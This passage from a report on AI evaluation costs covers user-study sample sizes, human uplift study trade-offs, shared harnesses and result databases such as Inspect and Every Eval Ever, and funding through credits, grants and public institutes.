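But automated tests don't always mislead. In Zhou and colleagues' study, customers simulated by GPT-4o were almost as good a guide as a second group of people. Leaving people out therefore does the most harm when a claim is about their health, work or behavior, and little harm in routine checks during development.

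### User studies on small budgets

Researchers in human–computer interaction (HCI) study how people use technology. They often work at the same universities as AI researchers but run user studies much more often. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025), which covers tools that help people come up with ideas, found user studies in 43 of 61 papers (70%). *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) found them in 25 of 48 (52%). According to *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), about a quarter of the language-model papers (36) at CHI, the field's main conference, examined how people perceive these models. That category excludes user studies done mainly to test a new system, so the total share with participants is probably higher.

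A tight budget doesn't have to keep people out of an evaluation, because the studies are small. The median study in the visualization review had 12 participants. Paying 12 people for an hour each costs $192 at Prolific's recommended $12 an hour plus its academic fee, or $1,800 at the $150 an hour that METR paid its first group of developers.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the HCI reviews cover tools made for people to use, while AI conferences also publish many other kinds of work. But a review of user studies from 2013 found a median of nine participants, so these samples have stayed small for over a decade. Researchers may choose small samples as much out of custom as because of cost.

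Twelve people are enough for some purposes. In the visualization studies, they typically try a system while researchers watch, then answer questions about it. If a problem affects a share q of all users, the probability that at least one of n participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − q)^n

A study with 12 participants has a 93% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in five. But such a study is poor at ranking systems. Even if every participant tries both systems, the average difference between the systems must be about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the per-person differences to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. An AI researcher who wants to separate models a few points apart would need hundreds or thousands of participants. Cost may therefore matter mainly because AI researchers usually want rankings, which are expensive to get from people, whereas HCI researchers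 are often content to find out what goes wrong.

### Which people, which tasks and for how long

Interviews with researchers who have run larger studies give better evidence about such compromises. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts on human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance, and interviewed 16. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them about biology. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants and the largest had nearly 5,000. The median was 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. With 110 people in two equal groups and success rates near 60%, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is about 26 percentage points.

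One expert studied legal work with law students instead of practicing lawyers, who charge too much for their time. The expert said that "you just run up against budget constraints and have to make these trade-offs."

The trade-off can be a sensible one. Let b be the difference between AI's effect on students and its effect on lawyers, σ the standard deviation of performance within each group, B the budget, and Cₗ and Cₛ the costs of one lawyer and one student. If half the participants get AI, the study with students has the smaller mean squared error as an estimate of the effect on lawyers when

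|b| < 2σ √((Cₗ − Cₛ) / B)

Suppose the task takes four hours, lawyers cost $300 an hour and students cost $30. With $20,000, the researcher can recruit 16 lawyers or 166 students. The students give the better estimate of AI's effect on lawyers unless the effect differs between the two groups by more than about 0.46 standard deviations. With $200,000, that limit falls to 0.15, so a team with more money has less reason to use students. But no team can be sure whether the difference exceeds the limit without testing some lawyers.

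Money isn't the only reason for such substitutes. Seven of the 16 studies concerned misuse by attackers, whom researchers can't recruit at any wage. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) reports that many studies on making websites usable for people with disabilities rely on their own authors, students or developers. Cost may be part of the reason, but these people are also the easiest to find.

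Settings and tasks follow a similar pattern. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use language models, lists 58 papers with laboratory experiments and 17 with field deployments. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) reports that evaluations of AI for data science mostly test whether it can replace people, and rarely test how well people and AI work together. Testing replacement is cheaper because it doesn't need participants, but it is also simpler to design.

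Cost probably affects the duration of studies most. By the estimates given earlier, each participant cost £32 in the eight-week persuasion study and £4 in a study of a single persuasive conversation, so a fixed budget covers an eighth as many people in the longer study. Since emotional dependence and similar harms develop over weeks or months, short studies are likely to miss them even with thousands of participants.

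Paskov and colleagues interviewed only people who had completed a study or were running one, so the interviews can't show how often cost stops a study altogether. Most interviewees worked at American universities or research institutes. The researchers repeatedly tried to reach more people at AI companies but interviewed only one, which they attributed to confidentiality. The sample therefore provides little evidence on whether companies with far more money make the same compromises.

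### Other reasons for leaving people out

Speed favors automated tests, because a benchmark can finish within a day of a model's release, while a study with people can take months, during which the model may change. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer access the earlier version. A promise from the company to keep the old version available would have helped, whereas more money for participants wouldn't have.

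Model changes also cause problems for automated research. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites an attempt to repeat 18 published studies that used OpenAI's models and had shared their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results. Model changes are therefore a reason to prefer short studies, but not necessarily to exclude human participants.

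Ethics review is another possible obstacle to studies with participants, since most benchmarks don't need it. But only 25.8% of the papers with participants in McKee's survey reported an independent review. The share was 53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI. Some researchers may have had a review and not mentioned it. If many went without one, the requirement can't have held them back much. The figures don't count any researchers who gave up on a study because they expected a slow review.

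Benchmarks also make comparison easier, since a team can rerun them on each new model without recruiting anyone. This is partly a matter of cost, because a team with enough money could recruit a new group for each model. Reviewers' expectations are another explanation, and one less tied to budgets. According to Baltes and colleagues, one set of guidelines for HCI calls for only a "modest technical evaluation" of the language model. Their own guidelines for software engineering call for established benchmarks, comparisons with older methods and statistical tests where these apply. They also call for checking models' outputs against human judgment, which needn't involve people using the system. A researcher with $5,000 might reasonably spend it on participants for an HCI paper and on model calls for a software engineering paper.

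Training probably matters as well. McKee notes that AI, psychology and HCI have traditionally been separate fields, and only half of the teams that Paskov and colleagues asked about included social scientists. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) urge AI developers to borrow experiments, interviews and joint design with users from HCI. Habits also affect how researchers run benchmarks. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites a review of 445 benchmarks, of which only 16% used any statistical test. Such a test costs almost nothing once the results exist, so a lack of money can't explain why so few benchmarks use one.

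Companies could pay for many of the studies that universities can't, but they have other priorities. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 186 reports that developers published with their models and on interviews with ten people from companies and nonprofits that build them. One company interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Even as Meta, Google and Anthropic grew, their reports became less detailed over successive releases, especially on topics such as bias and environmental impact. A shortage of money probably doesn't explain this, though an interviewee at a nonprofit mentioned a lack of research staff. The study left out evaluations of effects on users, so it provides evidence about developers' motives but not about how many studies with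 human participants they run.

These priorities may influence academics too. Weidinger and colleagues suspected that capability tests were so common partly because companies emphasized them when announcing new models.

### How to separate cost from the other explanations

The counts above can't establish that budgets cause the shortage of studies with people. Participants are rarer in AI papers than in HCI papers, but the two fields also differ in training, reviewers and research questions. Researchers' accounts of their own decisions are more direct evidence. The legal expert chose students because of the price of lawyers, and Kapoor and colleagues skipped a $20,000 benchmark run. But these accounts describe individual choices, not how the field would change if it had more money. METR did change the price when it cut developers' pay, but AI agents were improving at the same time, so the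 effect of the cut is uncertain too.

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if researchers could recruit participants for free:

| Main obstacle | Likely effect of free participants | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| money for participants | many more studies with people | nothing else needed |
| speed | larger studies, but still too late for a model's release | faster recruitment and analysis |
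| ethics review | more studies where review is quick | simpler review of low-risk studies |
| need to compare many models | more comparisons, but still slow ones | results that teams can reuse for later models |
| publication standards | little change | conferences that reward user studies |
| training | more studies by teams with social scientists | courses and joint projects |
| changing models | more short studies, few long ones | fixed versions of models |

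A funder could test these predictions with a lottery that gives one group of AI researchers $1,000 each for participants, a second group $1,000 each for model calls and a third group nothing. A year later, the funder would count how many in each group had run a study with people. If 9% would do so without help and the money for participants raised this to 20%, the formula for success rates given earlier implies that the funder would need about 160 researchers per group to detect the difference reliably. The grants would cost $320,000, less than the estimated participant bill for the 2025 persuasion experiments.

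The funder should also record how many people took part, who they were and how long they stayed. If the grants led to larger samples but no additional studies, cost would be limiting the size of studies, and some other factor would determine whether researchers involve people at all. Grants of $1,000 would reveal little about long studies or studies with expensive professionals, which would need a separate lottery with larger grants.

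Universities that already offer small grants could get weaker evidence at almost no cost by comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Because this comparison would include only researchers who had already thought of a study with human participants and applied for a grant, it would probably overstate what the same grants could do for the rest of the field.

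## Shared tools, tasks and records that lower the cost

Funders and institutes can give researchers more money, but they can also lower the cost of an evaluation by sharing resources that each team would otherwise pay for itself. Shared software mainly reduces the fixed cost, while shared results reduce the number of episodes a team has to run.

### Software for running tests

A harness is the program that gives an agent its tasks, runs it and scores the outcome. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single agent benchmark could take a week, partly because benchmarks and agents often need conflicting versions of the same software. The harness they built for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) cut this to hours. An agent's developer supplies one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The harness then starts a separate virtual machine for each task, copies the files to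 it, records every model call and its price, scores the answer and deletes the machine.

A week of work costs about $1,500 at $80,000 a year, the top salary in Active Site's research advert. A team that wants to run all nine HAL benchmarks could therefore save up to $14,000 in staff time, at a week per benchmark. That is about a third of what the leaderboard's episodes cost.

The harness can also use hundreds of virtual machines at once. If 300 tasks take half an hour each, one machine needs more than six days, and 100 machines need an hour and a half. The number of model calls and the total machine time stay the same. Running many agents together can also cause errors, because AI companies limit how many calls a customer can make per minute, and the agents quickly reach that limit. An agent that doesn't retry a rejected call returns nothing, and the harness may score this as a wrong answer.

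When one team fixes a shared tool, other teams benefit too. LiteLLM, a library that connects agents to different companies' models, at first couldn't turn on GPT-5's reasoning because it identified reasoning models by the names of OpenAI's earlier ones. Kapoor and colleagues fixed many bugs like this, which every other team would otherwise have run into.

There is better evidence that people use Inspect, a toolkit with a similar purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released it in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Inspect has more than 240 contributors. Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months, citing features "which would take us months to build ourselves." METR built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect.

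Inspect can also reduce the cost of episodes by sending model calls to the half-price batch services mentioned earlier. UK AISI's *Batch Mode* explains that these services suit agents poorly, because an agent must wait for each answer before choosing its next step. An answer usually takes less than an hour but can take 24. The average task in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* makes 262.5 calls, so at an hour per call it would take 11 days. Inspect can also store a model's outputs, so developers can correct the scoring program and rerun a test without paying for the same calls again. Stored outputs don't make pass^8 cheaper, because it requires eight new attempts.

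Inspect's ready-made evaluations come from a companion collection, Inspect Evals. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), written by the collection's maintainers, reports more than 70 evaluations, and UK AISI's *Inspect* now lists over 200. The collection needs maintenance because an update to an outside library can break an evaluation or change its results without anyone noticing. Arcadia Impact, which ran the collection in 2025, estimated in its funding request *Inspect Evals* that about three full-time staff would cost £90,000 for three months. AISI's contract provided £53,000, enough for 1.2 full-time staff.

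At the higher figure, upkeep costs £360,000 a year, or about £4,000 for each of the roughly 90 evaluations in the collection at the time. A team maintaining ten of them on its own at that rate would spend £40,000 a year. Sharing saves money once a few teams need the same tests, provided they trust the shared version. Users told Arcadia Impact that they often didn't trust it and ran their own checks for crashes, badly configured tools and faulty data. If ten teams each spend a week checking the same test, they duplicate nine weeks of work.

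The collection has since moved to a London nonprofit. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, the maintainers now accept code only from people they have approved, and ask everyone else to report problems. This should make quality easier to control, but it leaves more of the work to the maintainers.

### Results that more than one team can use

Even with better software, each team still pays for its own episodes. Hugging Face's article describes an AI company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to test many of the same models on the same benchmarks. They usually publish only a final score, so the next team can't do much with the result.

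The EvalEval Coalition wants to change this with Every Eval Ever, a common format and public database for evaluation results. The project began in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* names IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich among the institutions leading it. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe what a record contains:

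- who ran the test and where the result comes from
- which model they tested, and whose servers or software ran it
- the settings, such as the maximum length of an answer
- the scores, their uncertainty, and whether a high score is good or bad
- optionally, a second file with every prompt, answer and tool call

Contributors don't have to fill in all of this by hand, because conversion programs translate the logs of Inspect and two other popular harnesses.

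The optional file saves the most money. It lets a second team do more than quote the score. The team can apply a different scoring rule, look for cheating or estimate how hard each task is, all without running the tested system again. Srinivasan and Menzies reanalyzed HAL's SWE-bench records in a similar way. Princeton University publishes the complete logs of HAL's episodes in encrypted form so that programs collecting text from the web don't pick up the tasks and answers.

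Suppose a second team wants to repeat HAL's $40,000 set of tests and can reuse half of the results. It then pays $20,000. If N teams do this one after another, together they spend

total = $40,000 + (N − 1) × $20,000

For the company, university group, auditor and journalist, that is $100,000 instead of $160,000. The saving gets closer to half as more teams join.

Hugging Face's article makes the bolder claim that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined. This is doubtful for most agent benchmarks, because using every result twice halves the cost, and Ndzomga's selection of medium-difficulty tasks already saves about as much or more. The claim is more convincing for tests that involve training new models, which nobody has found a general way to shorten. For example, testing a single new design on The Well, a collection of physics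 and biology simulations, costs about $2,400 in GPU time. Teams can also combine the two methods where both work, which would cut the cost to a quarter if each method halves it.

How much a team can reuse depends on its question. A team comparing one new model with HAL's nine could in principle reuse the existing results and pay only for the new model, at an average of about $4,400. Those results won't help a team find out whether a model released last week is safe.

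The database held about 230,000 results in May 2026, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing these results would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. They assume 1,000 short questions per result, with a very cheap model for the lower figure and an expensive model plus a second model as judge for the higher one.

This estimate covers what the results cost to produce, not what anyone has saved. The model with the most results is GPT-4o, from 2024, which few teams would pay to test again. But the estimate leaves out the extra cost of testing agents, where sharing results is most valuable. The HAL team's 342 records make up 0.15% of the database, but the project behind them cost $40,000, about a ninth of the highest estimate for the whole database.

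Missing details make many of the records hard to reuse. In 98% of them, the service that ran the model isn't recorded. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, which covers 134,652 scores, finds that 78% of results lack at least one detail of the setup. Such details can change a score substantially. One LLaMA model has two published scores on the MMLU exam, 63.7 and 48.8, because the evaluators used different harnesses. The database keeps both, so anyone can see the conflict, but a team comparing its own model with this one has to find out which harness matches its own or pay for a new run.

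Some old results are also wrong or no longer comparable. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared the scores answer by answer. On one benchmark, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. On another, a change in the data-processing software had changed which questions were selected. Rerunning a small sample before relying on an old result would catch many such problems. If the second team reran a tenth of the HAL results it wanted to reuse, the check would cost about $2,000 and still leave $18,000 of the saving.

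### Software for live conversations

Studies that bring several people online together have an extra fixed cost, because someone has to write the program that matches them. The 2026 persuasion study needed AISI's engineers for this. Two free platforms, oTree and Empirica, already form groups, hold early arrivals on a waiting page, show each person the right screen and save the data. A team still has to add a chat window and connect it to a model.

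*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, illustrates the work involved in an evaluation with human participants. Its 284 participants (126 students and 158 people from Prolific) played 1,023 games. In each game, one participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, participants took it for the human 73% of the time.

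Each game takes five minutes from each of two people, so it costs the same $2.67 as a ten-minute conversation between one person and a model. At that rate, all 1,023 games would cost about $2,700, excluding time spent on instructions and waiting. The cash cost is lower if students take part for course credit.

The matching determines how much paid waiting comes on top. If people arrive at random, at an average of λ per minute, and a game starts as soon as g of them are present, the group's total waiting time in minutes is

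waiting = g(g − 1) / (2λ)

If one person arrives every two minutes, the first member of a pair waits two minutes, which costs 53 cents. Members of a group of four wait a combined 12 minutes, which costs $3.20. If the researcher invites everyone to start at the same hour and five people arrive per minute, the combined wait for four falls to 1.2 minutes and costs 32 cents. Jones and Bergen's participants played about seven games on average, so the cost of an initial wait was spread over those games. The five-minute limit also helps, because when games end together, fewer people wait for a new partner.

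Server time matters much less. A server that cost $50 for the whole study would add 5 cents per game. A shared platform therefore mainly saves the programmer's time and some of the waiting, but the researcher still has to pay people to play the games.

### Reusing what people have already done

Researchers can spend less on participant pay by reusing data from earlier participants. This works less well the more the data depend on the AI system those people used.

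| Stored data | What a later team can use | When reuse fails |
|---|---|---|
| people's results on a task without AI | a comparison for each new model | the task or the tools people normally use have changed |
| people's ratings of particular answers | a test for new automatic judges | the team needs ratings of a new model's answers |
| conversations with an AI system | opening messages, and examples of how people write | the team wants to know how people would respond to a new system |
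| a trial's control group | a comparison for people with a newer model | later participants have more experience with AI |

Of these shared resources, human baselines stay useful the longest. METR's RE-Bench has seven research engineering tasks, each with an eight-hour limit, and Hugging Face's article counts 71 attempts by experts. If each attempt took the full eight hours at $150 an hour, the experts' time cost about $85,000. Spread over 20 models, that is about $4,300 per model, and it falls further as METR or anyone else tests more models.

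Conversations go out of date sooner, because people respond to what the system just wrote. Suppose a shopper in an old τ-bench conversation typed a postcode because the agent asked for one. A new agent might ask for the order number instead, and the stored reply would make no sense. Only the opening message is safe to replay. Old conversations can still show how customers write. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used Zhou and colleagues' conversations for this purpose, but needed new participants to test its agents.

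No shared database yet covers data from human participants well. Every Eval Ever has 545 results for human performance, about 0.2% of its total, and IBM Research notes that the project only partly supports preference votes like those on Chatbot Arena.

### Common tasks, fixed models and staged releases

Experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed about human uplift studies also proposed a library of standard tasks for each field, which a group of organizations would write together. One expert saw "huge economies of scale" in this. If designing and testing a good laboratory task cost $200,000, for example, five organizations could each contribute one and have five to choose from. Their results would also be easier to compare. Some experts also recommended shared rules for control groups, such as which software people without AI may use.

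Another proposal was for AI companies to keep a model unchanged until a study ends, which would lower the cost of each usable episode. Suppose a comparison needs 376 conversations per group and costs about $2,000. If the company updates the model halfway through, the researcher has to spend another $1,000 repeating the second half with the original version, or start over with the new version if the original is no longer available. Paskov and colleagues point out that the comparison may still be valid if the update reaches all participants at once. The study then measures the effect of a changing product, which is useful for some purposes but not for judging one model.

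Researchers also need to know when a model has changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that the hosting company Together AI began serving a new version of DeepSeek's R1 model under the old name on the day it was released. By default, the service OpenRouter could send consecutive calls to copies of a model that were compressed to different degrees. Changing the version number with every update would cost these companies little, whereas keeping old models running uses computing capacity they could sell.

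The third proposal, comparing a product's first users with people still waiting for it, could remove participant pay. The expert who suggested it thought it would be inexpensive because companies often stagger releases anyway, when they can't supply everyone at once. Researchers can make the comparison if the company chooses the first users by lottery, or by some rule unrelated to what the users are like. Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes about 37,600 people per group, by the formula for success rates. Paying them for ten minutes each would cost about $200,000, but a large company could have that many users within hours.

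Releasing a product region by region is convenient, but people in the same region resemble each other, so each additional user provides less information. With 5,000 users in each of 20 regions and a correlation of 0.01 within regions, the correction given earlier divides the sample size by about 51, so 100,000 users provide as much information as roughly 2,000 independent ones. Using a lottery among individual users to decide who gets the product first avoids this loss. Staged releases also limit researchers to outcomes that the company can measure and is willing to share, and they come too late to help decide whether to release the product.

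Standard tasks can narrow what researchers study. Paskov and colleagues warn that researchers may settle on what they can measure rather than what matters. A library lowers the cost of its own tasks but not of others, so a team with a small budget has a strong reason to choose from it. Tasks that take an afternoon and have a clear right answer are the easiest to share, whereas emotional dependence on a chatbot takes months to develop and is hard to score. This narrowing is most dangerous in research on misuse. One of the experts stressed that finding no benefit from AI on one route to an attack doesn't rule out a benefit on others. If every team tests the same route, even many reassuring results would be little evidence about the rest.

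The experts suggested that organizers ask specialists whether a task resembles the real problem before anyone runs it, and agree in advance on what a given result would mean. They also suggested scoring several aspects of performance and the separate steps of a long task. These precautions make each task more expensive to develop, but a library can spread that cost over many studies. The precautions don't help with harms that no task covers yet, so funders who pay for a library would also need to set aside money for studies that don't use it.

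## Who pays: credits, grants, public institutes and companies

Shared tools make an evaluation cheaper, but someone still has to pay for model calls, participants and staff. Researchers outside AI companies can apply for free use of a company's models, time on public supercomputers, or cash from companies, governments and foundations. These funders may cover model calls and computing more readily than participants and staff, which would push researchers toward automated tests even where a study with people would be affordable. Funding programs from 2025 and 2026 fit this hypothesis well for small projects, but much less well for large ones.

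### Free model calls and computing

OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers API credits, which are prepaid or donated use of a company's models through its programming interface. The US government offers computing through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), and the UK government does so through its AI Research Resource (AIRR). The terms below come from OpenAI's program page, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's 2026 announcement, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) and *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call from UKRI, the UK's public research funder.

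| Program | Most a project can get | Time until work can start | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | $1,000 of model calls | a review every three months, then 4 to 6 weeks | use within 12 months; OpenAI's sharing and publication policy |
| Anthropic's AI for Science | $50,000 of model calls | monthly reviews, under earlier terms | Anthropic's usage policy |
| NAIRR (US) | no fixed limit | up to three months, then 1 to 3 weeks | use within 12 months; open publication of results |
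| AI Research Resource, smallest route (UK) | 10,000 GPU-hours | about one month | use within three months |

All four take applications throughout the year, and none of them pays participants or staff. UKRI tells applicants that "no funding is provided." According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the American program also provides only infrastructure and expects applicants to fund the research from other sources.

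Larger offers follow the same pattern. The UK government ran a call, now closed, for projects needing between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours. Its *Cloud access call* (2026) offered up to £400,000 of cloud computing per project, but only to small and medium-sized companies, which had one week in July to apply. Companies also gave mostly their own products when the NAIRR pilot began in 2024. FedScoop reported that Microsoft contributed $20 million of cloud credits and OpenAI up to $1 million of model credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects.

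The NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, and is now turning it into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run it, according to SDSC (2026). That money pays for staff to run the shared service, but not for staff to run the researchers' own studies.

These programs don't always suit automated tests either. OpenAI's $1,000 grant would pay for about 20 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, at $48.40 each, and a full run of PaperBench would take almost ten such grants. OpenAI doesn't top up a grant that runs out, so the researcher has to apply again. Someone who applies just after a quarterly review waits four months or more for the credits, and a newer model may be out by then. A company's credits work only with its own models, so comparing models from different companies requires a grant from each.

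Researchers can use GPU time only for models they can download. Based on the computation HELM needed for each open model, 10,000 GPU-hours would be enough to test 2 to 18 of them, and probably more on newer chips. GPU time wouldn't help with testing GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which run only on servers that their developers control or approve.

Both companies have also begun giving away subscriptions. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the offer lasts through 2027 and lets each researcher invite four colleagues. The offer is part of a $250 million initiative and starts with 10,000 users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). Anthropic has opened 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists. A subscription can save staff time, for instance on writing analysis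 code, but it is poorly suited to running thousands of test conversations and can't be used to pay participants.

### A $5,000 credit and a study with 750 people

Suppose a university group is testing whether a chatbot helps people recognize an illness. The group assigns 375 people to the chatbot and 375 to whatever they normally use, which is enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. Each session takes half an hour. The group has $5,000 in credits from the chatbot's developer.

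The hypothetical budget below uses the earlier rates of $12 an hour plus the academic fee for participants and $80,000 a year for staff. It assumes that one session in ten is unusable and that each chatbot conversation costs 40 cents, twice the earlier estimate for a persuasive conversation, because these conversations would probably be longer.

| Line | Cost | Can credits pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 375 conversations with the chatbot | $150 | yes |
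| 1,000 trial runs with a simulated user | $600 | yes |
| scoring the answers with a model | $50 | yes |
| pay for 750 participants | $4,500 | no |
| platform fee | $1,500 | no |
| replacing 75 unusable sessions | $600 | no |
| 20 hours of doctors' time at $150 | $3,000 | no |
| server | $50 | no |
| research assistant for three months | $20,000 | no |
| **Total** | **$30,450** | **$800** |

The credits therefore cover less than 3% of the budget, and $4,200 of them go unused. In general,

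amount covered = the smaller of the credit and the cost of model calls

so a $50,000 credit would cover the same $800. The group could spend the unused $4,200 on 7,000 more conversations with simulated users, at 60 cents each. If it has no other money, those conversations are free and each participant costs $8. That is how credits could tilt research, even though nobody at the company intends it.

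Staff make up two thirds of the total cost. A group with a salaried researcher or a PhD student available needs only $9,650 in cash, which makes the study much more feasible. But the university then pays for the staff time, the largest expense, without listing it in the study's budget.

Some funders give cash as well as credits. In 2025, Anthropic announced research awards for studies of AI's economic effects, which gave recipients $5,000 in credits and $10,000 to $50,000 in cash for data, assistants or other direct costs. The smallest award would cover everything in the example except the assistant, and a $30,000 award would cover the assistant too. Recipients had to share their findings within six months. Anthropic no longer accepts applications for these awards.

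### Grants that can pay for people

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered several other cash grants. The details below come from OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of its wellbeing grants, Vota's *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (2026) and Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026).

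| Program | Total | Size of each grant | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mental health | up to $2 million | not published | studies, datasets and tests | applications closed in December 2025 |
| Anthropic, users' wellbeing | $5 million | typically $500,000 to $1.5 million | open-source evaluations | applications closed in September 2026 |
| Anthropic, Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | mostly $5 million to $30 million | large trials and pilot programs | announced in July 2026 |

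Cash grants can be quick. OpenAI stopped taking applications on December 19 and promised decisions by January 15, which is much faster than its credit program can be. But it received more than 1,000 applications. If the average grant was $50,000, at most 40 applications, or 4%, could succeed. The NSF funded 19% of proposals. The number of applications suggests that many researchers want to do this work and lack the money, though applying takes less effort than finishing a study.

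Anthropic's wellbeing grants are large enough to pay clinicians, researchers and participants, but the company wants tests that any developer can run. It asks for realistic conversations over many turns and automatic graders that the team has checked against expert judgement. Much of the money may therefore pay people to build automated tests. That could be a good use of it, since chatbot developers need tests they can rerun before every release, but these tests assess only what the model writes, so they can't measure how users feel a month later.

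Philanthropic money has often had a similar purpose. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for harder benchmarks, better evaluation science and better access for outside evaluators. The call's outline has no separate heading for studies of people using AI, although the work on "improving baselines" could include paying people to attempt the same tasks as a model. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants for benchmarks ranged from $0.5 million to $2.9 million. Writing tasks is mostly staff work, so funders have evidently paid for a lot of staff to build benchmarks, and the part of the hypothesis that says they don't pay for staff looks wrong.

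The Economic Futures Research Fund is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. It has $200 million, 40 times as much as the wellbeing program, and Anthropic wants to spend it on large randomized trials and pilots. Most of these would test policies such as retraining or income support, so they aren't evaluations of AI systems. But one of the fund's five research areas includes experiments that would give AI systems to randomly chosen companies or teams and measure what AI does for the people who use it.

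Anthropic won't directly fund anything under $1 million, so few university groups could apply with a study of ordinary size. That minimum is about 33 times the cost of the 750-person example. For the median study that Paskov and colleagues heard about, which had 110 participants, it would come to about $9,100 per person. Anthropic says it learned from its earlier program how hard it is to manage many small grants at once. This is probably the main reason small grants come as credits. A company can add credits to an account in minutes, and nobody has to check how the recipient spent them. Credits cost the company less than the list price if it makes any profit on model calls. Anthropic is also looking for partners to run a program of small pilots, which might avoid the problem.

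Some small cash grants pay for participants. The University of Amsterdam offered its own psychologists €1,000 of Prolific time, which is similar to OpenAI's $1,000 credit in size and in its light review. Researchers at any university in a supported country can apply for the OpenAI credit. Even with the platform fee already covered, the Amsterdam grant would pay for at most about 200 of the 750 participants in the example.

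Funders can also pay researchers directly. Anthropic's fellowship gives people a stipend for four months of AI safety research, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from the program. Each fellow's computing allowance totals about $60,000, twice the entire budget of the 750-person study. Although the company also pays for the researcher's time, the computing allowance still makes an automated project the natural choice.

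### Governments and groups of companies

The UK AI Security Institute has spent far more on people than any credit program has. Participants in its two persuasion projects cost an estimated £700,000. It also commissioned the computer security trial and paid for staff to maintain Inspect Evals. A government institute can treat participant pay as an ordinary research expense because it needs the results for its own work. But the institute also chooses the questions, and a study of how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers may not fit a national security program even if it is just as valuable.

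Groups of companies have paid for participants too. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the biology trial and also runs the AI Safety Fund, which started in 2023 with more than $10 million from four AI companies and several philanthropists. At the 2025 price, the two trials a year that Righetti proposed would cost each of four companies $950,000 a year. Anthropic's new economic fund could pay for 52 years of them. Companies can afford such trials, so if they don't happen, the reason must be priorities or a shortage of people to run them.

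The programs differ more in the size of their awards than in what the awards pay for. A researcher who needs $1,000 can get model calls through a short form, and an organization that needs $1 million can apply for money to spend on people. Most of the studies described in this reference fall in between, needing $5,000 to $100,000 in cash for participants and perhaps an assistant. The awards that fitted them best have closed. UKRI could help measure the effect of this gap, because it allocates some of its computing by lottery among applications of similar quality. Following up the winners and losers would show whether free computing leads researchers to run more automated tests and fewer studies with people.

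### When the tested company pays

A company that funds tests of its own models can influence what the public learns without changing any data, by choosing which questions to fund, which results to publish, and whom to fund next.

Even a mild preference for good news can distort the record. Let f be the share of studies with results favorable to the company, and q the chance that an unfavorable study gets published. If all the favorable ones appear, then

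favorable share of published studies = f / (f + (1 − f)q)

If half of all results are favorable and half of the unfavorable ones go unpublished, two thirds of the published studies will be favorable. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many studies are missing.

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their experts. Nine had been published, four were under review, and the researchers didn't expect to publish the other three because of security or commercial secrecy. This doesn't show that companies suppressed bad results, and there may be good reasons to keep a study of how to attack a computer network secret. One expert also complained that companies' published reports on their models often leave out whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week for the task.

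Recipients of credits from OpenAI or Anthropic have to follow the companies' ordinary usage policies. Anthropic's earlier terms for its science credits made no exception for red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A team that sends many harmful prompts could lose its account halfway through a study. OpenAI lets safety researchers appeal if they think it suspended them by mistake. Paying customers face the same rules, so refusing the credits wouldn't avoid this risk.

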